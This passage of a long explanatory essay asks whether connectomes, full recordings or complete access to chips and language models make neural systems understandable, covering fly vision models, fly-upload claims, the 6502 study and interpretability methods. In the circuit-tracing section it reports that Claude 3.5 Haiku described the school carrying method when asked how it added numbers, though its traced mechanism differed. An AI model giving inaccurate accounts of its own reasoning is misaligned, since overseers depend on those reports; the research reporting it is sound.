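Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond more to light appearing and others to light disappearing. Scientists already knew the preference of 32 cell types, and the models' typical prediction was correct for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion.

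Both the wiring and the task training contributed to the network's predictions. When the team kept the wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random, the network still predicted cells' preferences for light or dark, but not their preferred directions of motion. When the team trained a network on the task but specified only which types of cell connect, it predicted neural activity poorly.

Even with the full wiring and the task, the 50 versions did not all reach the same solution. In a real fly, T4c cells respond to upward motion. They did so in some versions, but in others they preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. The upward group, which matches the real fly, had the lowest error, but a gap of less than 0.4% between it and the downward group is a weak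 basis for choosing. The two groups also differed in Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c. Mi4 preferred light and Mi9 preferred dark in the upward group, and these preferences were swapped in the downward group. A scientist who had recorded only from T4c could therefore have rejected the downward versions and inferred the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

Lappalainen and colleagues think the method worked partly because most neurons connect to only a few others. Each missing connection removes an unknown strength, leaving fewer ways to perform the task. They tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring but not its connection strengths, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80%.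 If the copy also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

The fly model omits electrical synapses and neuromodulators, and treats motion detection as the circuit's only function. It was also mostly tested against facts already in the literature. The neuroscientist John Tuthill told The Transmitter that most models published in the field so far have likewise predicted simple functions that scientists already understood from recordings. He expects the approach to become more informative as it develops.

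Some predictions also go beyond what is known. Lappalainen's models suggest that five more cell types might respond to motion. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly's wiring to propose that six little-studied cell types respond to the angle of an edge and help the fly see shapes. Recordings from those cells could prove him wrong, so this is a harder test than matching old results.

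### How many neurons must researchers record?

The T4c example raises the possibility that a few recordings could determine what a connectome does not. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many recordings that would take. They used a simulated network, the teacher, to stand in for a brain. A second network, the student, had the same connections but did not start with the teacher's cell properties, such as how strongly each cell reacts to its input. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

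Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance. The method failed without the connectome. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on how many neurons it had. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe what all the neurons are doing together. If the activity of every cell in a fly's compass depended only on the direction the fly was facing, a few recordings might be enough whether the compass had 50 cells or 50,000. The choice of neurons also matters, and the theory estimates which ones would be most informative to record.

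In these simulations, the student was governed by the same kind of equations as the teacher, but a model of a real worm would not share the worm's kind of equations unless it included the neuropeptides. The result is also less encouraging for a brain area that holds many unrelated memories, because activity there presumably has many more dimensions than activity in a compass circuit.

### Wiring and activity in the same mouse

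In 1979, Francis Crick said neuroscientists should not bother asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has since come fairly close to providing both. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project's researchers showed videos to a mouse and used calcium imaging to record about 75,000 neurons in four visual areas. They then cut the same tissue into almost 28,000 slices over 12 days and photographed them with electron microscopes for six months. The images contain more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but people have so far corrected the automated tracing for only some of the neurons.

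The team could find the recorded neurons in the images, so they could compare the neurons' responses with their connections. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. Earlier studies had seen this in smaller samples, and the new data show that it holds across layers of the cortex and between visual areas.

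The tendency of connected cells to respond alike is of limited help in reading a circuit from its wiring alone. Suppose one group of strongly interconnected cells responds to horizontal edges and another to vertical ones. Someone with only the wiring diagram could find both groups, but would have to record a few cells from each to tell which was which. Labels for the unrecorded cells would still be guesses, because many connected cells respond differently.

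### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The claim reached millions of people.

Eon had connected two existing models: a simulation of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and a simulated body called NeuroMechFly. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the brain model contained the wiring, connection strengths based on synapse counts, a label for each neuron as exciting or inhibiting, and a simple firing rule shared by all neurons. The brain map did not extend to the neurons that control the muscles, so Eon linked the brain model's output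 to movement patterns that came with the body. The simulation also left out plasticity, the changes in synapses that come with learning, so the virtual fly could not form long-term memories.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest than the headlines and calls the project a work in progress. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company, said he had warned it not to claim, without very good evidence, that it had uploaded a fly. Press reports gave accuracy figures of 91% and 95%. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* attributes the 95% figure to Shiu's model, which had no body, so that figure can't show how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

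Scrambling the brain's connections and running the simulation again would be a useful test. If the fly still walked and groomed normally, the behaviour would be coming mainly from the body model. Outside researchers would have needed the code that joins the brain to the body to try this, but The Decoder reported in March that Eon had not released it. Carboncopies responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and standards for judging such claims.

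A second wave of claims followed the release of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. By September, people were posting videos of fly brains that appeared to play the shooting game *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind the videos. Most of the projects whose code he found had no complete loop from the senses to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said it was overtrained on a single song and could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

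### Why learned content is harder

The fly's motion circuit repeats one small arrangement of cells hundreds of times, so Lappalainen and colleagues could give all cells of a type the same properties. In a circuit that stores what one animal has learned, the differences between cells of the same type may be what matters. The woman's cells for the church and the bank are probably of the same type, and a model that gave both the same average connections would lose her route to the bakery.

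The researchers also knew that the task was to detect motion, and they could train a model to do it without knowing anything about the life of a particular fly. An equivalent task for the woman's hippocampus would be to walk from her kitchen to the bakery. To train a model on that, the researchers would have to supply the route, including the left turn at the church, which is the content they were hoping to read out. They might instead train the model to find its way around towns in general, and hope that this determines the properties of the cells while her wiring supplies the details of her own town. That would avoid the circularity, but only work if the wiring holds those details in a form that the model's simplifications preserve.

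In simple models of memory, theorists can study how to work backwards from connections to memories. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* does this for networks related to the Hopfield model, in which a memory is a pattern of active and inactive cells. Write x = 1 for an active cell and x = −1 for an inactive one. In the basic version of the model, the strength of the connection between cells i and j is the sum, over all stored memories, of

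xᵢ × xⱼ

Suppose three cells store one memory, in which the first two are active and the third is not. The connection between the first two has a strength of 1, and each of their connections to the third has a strength of −1. A reader who knows the rule can work out from these strengths that the first two cells had the same state and the third had the opposite one, but not whether the first two were active or the third was, because both patterns give the same strengths. When many memories are stored in the same connections, recovering any one pattern becomes a statistical problem.

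Nobody knows the storage rule for a real brain, and someone who recovered the right pattern would still need other evidence to connect it to the church.

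## Whether complete access to a system would make it understandable

Connectomes leave out so much that missing data could be why the brain is hard to understand. Nobody can test this on a brain yet, because nobody has complete data on one. But researchers can test it on machines whose every part they can measure, and engineers already know how some of these machines work.

### A computer chip under the neuroscientist's tools

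The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal this process. They used a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours", but studied only how each game starts up.

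"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" starts with a perfect connectome of a chip's 3,510 transistors. Earlier work had applied a program that sorts neurons into types by their connections to part of this chip. The program found several types of transistor, including one that stores information and one that controls the registers, where the chip keeps the numbers it is working on. These groups do different jobs, but the transistors in them are all physically the same type, and a list of groups doesn't reveal that the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

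Next, Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games and not others because they do small jobs, such as part of an addition, that only some of the games needed. A careless scientist might wrongly conclude that one of these transistors is specific to *Donkey Kong*.

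Jonas and Kording then treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, like those of neurons in the visual system. They knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they show have no direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of a game differ in both brightness and chip activity.

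Dimension reduction came closest to recovering the chip's design. This method looks for a few underlying signals that account for the activity of many parts, and here it reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. One followed the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations. Another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. Both matter to the design, but they don't show what the chip reads or what it does with that data. The method also assumes that each transistor's activity is a weighted sum of the underlying signals, whereas transistors act as switches. In addition, the test covered only the starting of three games, which uses only some of what the chip can do.

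Other methods did no better. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products. A test for whether one area influenced another found some real connections but missed others.

Jonas and Kording mostly applied each method without a hypothesis about the chip, which is not how a good neuroscientist would work. They concede that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. Their study shows that complete data and standard analyses are not enough to reveal the chip's design, but it doesn't rule out that some other experiment could.

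Even a method that explained every transistor in the 6502 would not have explained *Donkey Kong*, because the game is a program in memory. The 6502's designers understood the chip completely in 1975, six years before the game came out.

### Sealed layers and an evolved circuit

Defenders of neuroscience can reply that a chip is an unfair test. Engineers build transistors into logic gates, then adders, then a processor, and they design each layer to depend only on the outputs of the one below. A programmer can therefore ignore the gates, and nobody could tell which game is running by watching one gate. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain is layered this way. If it isn't, single cells may be more closely related to behaviour than single transistors. Jonas and Kording themselves mention neurons in the worm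 and the fly whose loss markedly affects behaviour, and Salzman's weak current changed what monkeys reported seeing.

This reply implies that the chip is a poor guide to the brain, but not that the brain is easier to understand. Sealed layers let an engineer ignore most physical details. Without them, any physical detail might matter.

In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a program that imitated evolution to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a chip whose connections can be reset by software. The program tried random circuits on the real chip, kept those that did best, and recombined them with random changes. After several thousand generations, it had a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly. The circuit used at most 100 logic cells and had no clock, which a human designer would normally have used to time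 the tones.

Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Most did not, but a few affected the result even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They must have acted through a physical route missing from the circuit diagram, perhaps the power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wires. The circuit also worked less well on a different part of the same chip. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained part of how it worked, but they had to study the physical circuit as well as its diagram.

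Brains also evolved, and natural selection did not require their layers to stay separate. The worm's neuropeptides, whose routes the connectome does not show, are a biological example of the same problem.

### Networks in which every number is available

Artificial neural networks are a fairer comparison, because they learn their abilities and nobody designs the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure, replicate and change everything inside a language model and in its training history. Even so, mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain such networks, has produced many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

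It has fully explained some small networks. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a network to add two numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network first memorised the examples, then abruptly began to get new sums right, a change known as grokking. They found that it had come to treat each number as an angle, and that it added angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

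cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Large language models are much harder, partly because their units have mixed selectivity, as many neurons do. Researchers therefore look for meaningful patterns across many units, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds the model's activity x from a few of them at a time. In a common version, training minimises

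‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where aᵢ is how strongly pattern i is present. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is strongest and give it a name. In 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

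Activity rebuilt from the patterns in a dictionary differs from the original. In 2024, when OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with a version rebuilt from 16 million patterns, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists such errors among the field's unsolved problems. The patterns also depend on the size of the dictionary, because a bigger one often splits a single pattern into several. Nor does a dictionary show how the model uses the patterns it lists.

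Circuit tracing tries to work out which of these patterns influence which others as the model answers a particular prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated patterns for Texas, which then led to "Austin". To add two numbers, it estimated the rough size of the sum along one route and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. Circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and each diagram explains only one prompt.

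### Reading and swapping a model's unspoken words

The most complete success so far is Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either at once or later. They calculated how a small change to the activity h in one layer would affect the final layer, which the model converts directly into a score for every word, and averaged the result over positions in 1,000 texts:

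J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The team's method, called the Jacobian lens, applies J to the model's activity at any moment and then uses the model's own conversion into words. This produces a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to output.

When given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it for the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such a swap made the predicted answer the model's first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

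The lens finds where the content is, puts a word to it and lets researchers test whether the model uses it. No brain decoder has done as much. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, write that an experiment of this kind "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

The swaps also show when a readable word has no effect on what the model does. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" during all three tasks, so a scientist who could only decode the patterns would have had no reason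 to expect this difference.

Most of the model's activity remains unexplained, since the patterns that the lens can read account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the strongest of these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of a passage, but its success at multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. Much of the model's ability to produce ordinary language must therefore depend on activity that the lens cannot read.

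The lens also gives only lists of single words, with no grammar. If a model were planning a walk with a left turn at the church and a right turn at the bank, the list might contain "left", "right", "church" and "bank" without showing which turn goes with which landmark. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The researchers can't make sense of some later lists, and they don't yet know what causes a concept to enter the part of the activity that the lens can read.

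Anthropic made both the models and the method, so outside checks are important. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work, replicated some of the findings on another model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he calls the evidence compelling and the lens useful but limited.

Neuroscientists could not easily copy the method. A language model has a built-in way to convert its activity into words, and a computer can calculate how every unit affects every later word. To get the same data from the woman who knows the way to the bakery, researchers would have to nudge her neurons one at a time, in a great many situations, and measure how each nudge changed what she said afterward. They would also miss anything she knows but can't put into words.

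### Several explanations of one network

With complete access, researchers can also check how many explanations fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits within one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also fitted the same network, and one algorithm could match several parts of it.

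An invented example shows how this can happen. A hall light has two switches and should be on when exactly one of them is up. A network of four units controls the light. E is active when at least one switch is up, B when both are up, F when only the first is up and S when only the second is up. The network turns the light on if E − B + F + S is more than 0.5.

| Switches up | E | B | F | S | E − B | F + S | Light |
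|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | On |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | On |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |

One researcher deletes F and S, finds that the light still works, and reports that the network computes "either but not both". Another deletes E and B and reports that it computes "the first alone or the second alone". Comparing the sums would settle this argument. When one switch is up, the sum is 2 in the full network but only 1 after either deletion, so all four units contribute.

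Stricter tests inside the system don't always help. Suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high means "yes", but it computes "or" if low means "yes", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Measuring the gate can't show which reading is right. Someone would have to look elsewhere in the machine to find out what the voltages stand for, just as the stranger with the woman's brain recording needs to know about her town.

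Méloux and colleagues note that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a single correct explanation of it. For those who want to choose between explanations, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging them by the virtues philosophers of science look for in a theory, such as simplicity.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even a unique explanation might take too long to find. Suppose a network has 100 parts, and a researcher wants the smallest set of them that still gives the right answers when she removes the rest. Each part is either in the set or out of it, so the number of possible sets is

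2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰

At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still be easy if there is a shortcut. A satellite navigator quickly finds the shortest of a vast number of routes because it can rule out most of them without trying them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether similar shortcuts exist for finding circuits in simple layered networks. They proved that, for many versions of the problem, no method can be fast on every network if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Many versions remain hard even if an approximate answer will do.

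Looking only for small circuits is not a general solution either. There are about 75 million ways to choose five parts out of 100, and a computer working at the same speed could test them all in under a tenth of a second. But there are about 8 × 10²⁷ ways to choose five out of a million, and testing them all would take some 260 billion years.

Easier questions can be answered quickly. The researcher could remove one part at a time and put it back only if the network fails without it. With 100 parts, this takes 100 tests and leaves a working circuit, though it may not be the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues also show that it is easy to find the artificial equivalent of concept cells, which are units that respond to one given set of inputs and not to another. Such units can therefore be easy to find even in a network where finding the smallest circuit is practically impossible.

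These are worst-case results, so every method will be slow on some networks. Mathematicians usually build the difficult networks in such proofs to encode a logic puzzle, and training might never produce anything like them. Airlines and chip designers routinely solve large instances of problems that are just as hard in the worst case, because real examples have structure that software can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too, but nobody has proved that they do. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a practical approach and develops automatic searches that give guarantees about the circuits they find.

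Each test on a brain is an experiment on a living animal, which takes far longer than the billionth of a second a computer needs for a test. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, argues that the number of experiments needed for the most complete kinds of causal understanding could grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### When there may be nothing short to find

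Lillicrap and Kording doubt that trained networks can be described briefly, because most of what such a network contains comes from the world, which is full of details that follow from no general rule. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song is about red ones. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know similar facts about each. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019, researchers had trouble compressing networks that recognise photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

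The genome supports part of their argument. It holds at most 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. That is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so genes can't specify each connection.

Many neuroscientists hope for a description at an intermediate level, like temperature and pressure, which summarise a gas without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording answer that atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose the effects of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Short summaries do exist for some networks. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) reports that six numbers are enough to describe the activity of a simulated network of 5,000 neurons. But that network's connections are very simple, and it has not learned anything about the world.

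Whether a trained network has a short description seems to depend on what it has learned. Addition follows a rule, and the network that adds on a clock face has a short description. Networks also usually become less complex when they grok, as if they had replaced a list of examples with a rule. No rule gives the position of every church in a town, so a network that had learned those positions would probably not have a short description.

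A long description can also be easy to understand. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory by much, yet anyone can use one, because its entries are separate and a single rule explains how to look them up. If the woman's brain stored her routes in a similar way, neuroscientists could explain the rule in a page and leave the routes as a long list. The argument about balloons shows that the list will be long, but not that the rule for reading it will be. The greater danger is that brains, like many artificial networks, use the same connections for many memories, so nobody can read any part of the list on its own.

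Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that some networks are impossible to understand. Such a proof will be hard to get if understanding a network means having a short description of it, and any kind of description counts. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent system of mathematical proof has a limit on length, and can't prove that a particular object's shortest description is longer than that limit. A proof about one restricted kind of description might still be possible.

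### Humphries's three conditions

In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries argues that people will fully understand the brain only if there is a finite amount to know about it, they have physical access to that knowledge, and they are able to understand it. He multiplies the three probabilities. If each were 0.79, the result would be

0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.49

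so failure would be slightly more likely than success even though each condition was likely to hold.

This calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. The probability that all three hold could be as high as 0.79 if they tended to hold together, or as low as 0.37 if they tended to exclude each other. A link between the conditions seems plausible, because a brain with a short description would probably require less access and be easier to understand.

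The first condition is also stricter than necessary. Humphries supports the idea that knowledge is infinite by citing the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that every good explanation raises a new question about why it is true. Even if he is right, engineers understand the 6502 without answering every question about the physics of silicon. Neuroscientists could likewise explain how the woman finds the bakery while leaving other questions open.

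Humphries doubts that human brains will ever meet the second condition, partly because their tissue scatters light. Artificial networks meet it completely, which makes them a good test of the third. So far, people have understood some small networks well and large ones in part. Humphries also cites the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks humans can no more grasp human consciousness than an armadillo can grasp mathematics. The progress with artificial networks doesn't support McGinn's pessimism, but it doesn't refute it either, because these networks may not be conscious.

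If we cannot fully understand the brain, Humphries would settle for being able to predict behaviour from brain activity, and how interventions would affect both, well enough to repair a brain when it goes wrong.

### Does a good simulation count as understanding?

Humphries treats prediction as a fallback, but Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, would count it as understanding. Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Lichtman, who maps brains at Harvard, doubt that anyone will reduce an evolved brain to a simple model that a person can follow. They propose judging our understanding of a circuit by whether we can simulate its activity, predict what happens when someone silences cells or cuts connections, and generate artificial connectomes that look and perhaps work like real ones.

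Someone could meet the first two standards for the 6502 without knowing how the chip works. Jonas and Kording's simulator reproduces the activity of every transistor, and a user can predict the effect of removing any transistor by removing it in the simulation. The user could do this without ever having heard of instructions or registers. A language model is an even simpler case, since running an exact copy of its weights is enough to predict everything it will do.

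Artificial connectomes would show that an AI system had learned general rules of wiring, but they would not help with any particular memory. For example, a convincing artificial hippocampus might encode a memory of a route through a town that doesn't exist.

There are still good reasons to want these standards. Testing predictions can show scientists that they are wrong about a circuit, which they might never find out if they relied on feeling that they understood it. For a doctor choosing which cells to stimulate, a reliable forecast may be more useful than an elegant theory. Predicting the effects of new interventions is also a large part of what an explanation should allow. But to find out what the woman would do if workmen closed a street, researchers would have to run the simulation again for each street. If they knew that she had a map in her head and not a list of turns, they could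 work out what she would do for most streets without running it.

A perfect simulation of a brain would put neuroscientists roughly where researchers on language models are now. They could measure and change every part, but would still have to work out what the parts do. The simulation would solve the problem of access that Humphries describes, and researchers could test ideas without operating on a patient. But asking the simulation the way to the bakery would tell them no more about the woman's neurons than asking her would.

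## What engineers can copy from a brain whose content they cannot read

Engineers who want a machine that can find its way around a town don't have to know how the woman's brain stores her route to the bakery. They have other options, each of which requires different knowledge. They could copy the way her brain learns routes and let the machine learn its own. They could copy how her brain is laid out, or copy the whole brain, route included, and run it on a computer. Or they could record her brain activity while she thinks about the walk and use the recordings to train an artificial network.

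| What engineers copy | What they must understand | What they must measure |
|---|---|---|
| The learning procedure | How experience changes the brain, and which signals guide the change | When and how synapses change |
| The large-scale organisation | Which features of the layout produce the ability they want | Areas, cell types and the main pathways between them |
| One particular brain, with its learned content | How every kind of cell and synapse behaves | All the neurons and connections in that brain, and much of its chemistry |
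| Patterns of activity, as training data | How to match the recordings to parts of an artificial network | Activity in a living brain during a known task |

### What a circuit does and how it does it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence long before neuroscientists understand the brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write their own code to do it. They don't need to copy the circuit's mechanism, which may be hopelessly complicated.

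Byrnes's example is the crustacean stomach circuit, which decades of work have not fully explained. The circuit only has to produce a rhythm, which he can do with one line of code. He expects mechanisms in the brain to be messy because natural selection can exploit any physical effect, as Thompson's evolved circuit did. He thinks the useful part should be simpler because animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so a circuit that helps an animal must help for some reason that a person could state.

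The reason a brain function is useful may be easy to state even when the function itself is hard to specify. People can easily explain why it is useful to recognise a cat from any angle, yet engineers spent decades writing vision programs that fell far short of human sight. They succeeded when they wrote programs that learn from millions of photographs.

Byrnes's argument still holds for the learning program. He is most confident about the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict and act. The argument doesn't extend to what the neocortex has learned, such as where the streets are in the woman's town.

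Byrnes also makes exceptions for the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure that helps control hunger, thirst and hormones. He imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others. Natural selection would preserve it, but what it computes would have no simple description. For the same reason, he thinks a worm's nervous system may be harder to understand than human intelligence. Engineers can aim for known human abilities such as conversation and invention, whereas some detail of the worm might matter only in an event that happens once every five generations.

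### How much of the brain learns from scratch?

The case for copying a learner is stronger if most of the brain learns from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume does nothing useful until it has learned to. He includes the cortex and the striatum beneath it, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which adds about 10%. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth.

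Genes could still supply the cortex's learning rules, its overall layout and settings such as how fast each area learns, so he doesn't mean that the cortex starts out blank. Similarly, engineers design much of an artificial network with random starting weights before it learns anything.

Part of Byrnes's evidence is that some wiring seems to be random at a small scale. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify all their connections, and genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals can use them only by learning what each combination means.

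The neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws a different lesson from the same shortage of genetic information, which he calls the genomic bottleneck. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), he argues that genomes therefore had to evolve compact rules for wiring brains, and that animals owe more of their behaviour to this inherited wiring than to clever learning. For example, a foal can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time to learn how.

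Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. A foal's brainstem and spinal cord might produce its first steps while its cortex is still learning. Studies of newborns could help settle this, but they are hard to interpret. By the age of three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, and it may have begun learning in the womb. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out theirs.

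Volume is also a poor measure of how much engineers would have to copy. The tenth of the brain that doesn't learn from scratch includes the circuits behind hunger, fear and other drives, so it may determine much of what a person wants. Byrnes imagines a bird that can tell from birth whether a song is good but has to learn to sing one by trial and error. If an engineer copied only the bird's learning system, the machine would be able to learn, but nothing would make it learn to sing.

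### Is the learning procedure itself readable?

Byrnes expects the brain's learning rules to be fairly simple because they have to work on almost anything. People invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing their ancestors dealt with, so a learner made of thousands of specialized parts would have had no parts suited to it. He finds it plausible that a learner built on general principles, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, could get that far.

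Artificial networks show that a simple procedure can produce complex abilities, but not that the brain uses one. Most of them learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Real neurons can't do this in the standard way, because each error signal would have to travel back through connections that match the forward ones in strength. Researchers have proposed many procedures that neurons could carry out and that might achieve much the same result, but they haven't agreed on which, if any, the brain uses.

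Some learning rules also have surprising details. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes describes how animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours after they ate it. Within 15 to 30 minutes, a new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons. One lasts about three hours and the other about eight, and they presumably keep a trace of the taste until the nausea arrives. A scientist who assumed that these neurons' behavior depends only on what happened in the last few seconds could not make sense of the data.

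Engineers can leave out details like this if they don't need a machine that avoids bad oysters. They can also use procedures that no brain uses, and mostly have. One of the closest matches so far is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction of future reward whenever that prediction changes. Computer scientists had already developed it when Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys seemed to signal the same kind of prediction error.

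Being unable to read the brain's content is less of an obstacle here than for the other options, because engineers can study how synapses change without knowing what any of them stores. Byrnes thinks it could take them five years or a hundred to learn enough.

### Copying the layout

In *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, first published in *Wired* in February 2018, the MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo argues for using brain measurements to guide the design of artificial systems. He says that so many algorithms could explain an ability like sight that engineers working alone would struggle to find the right one, and that measurements of real brains narrow the search.

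DiCarlo concludes that working backwards from the brain may be a faster and safer route to AI than ignoring it. His main evidence is the success of artificial vision from 2012 onwards. Engineers had built networks with many layers, like the visual system, and trained them on tasks that people do well.

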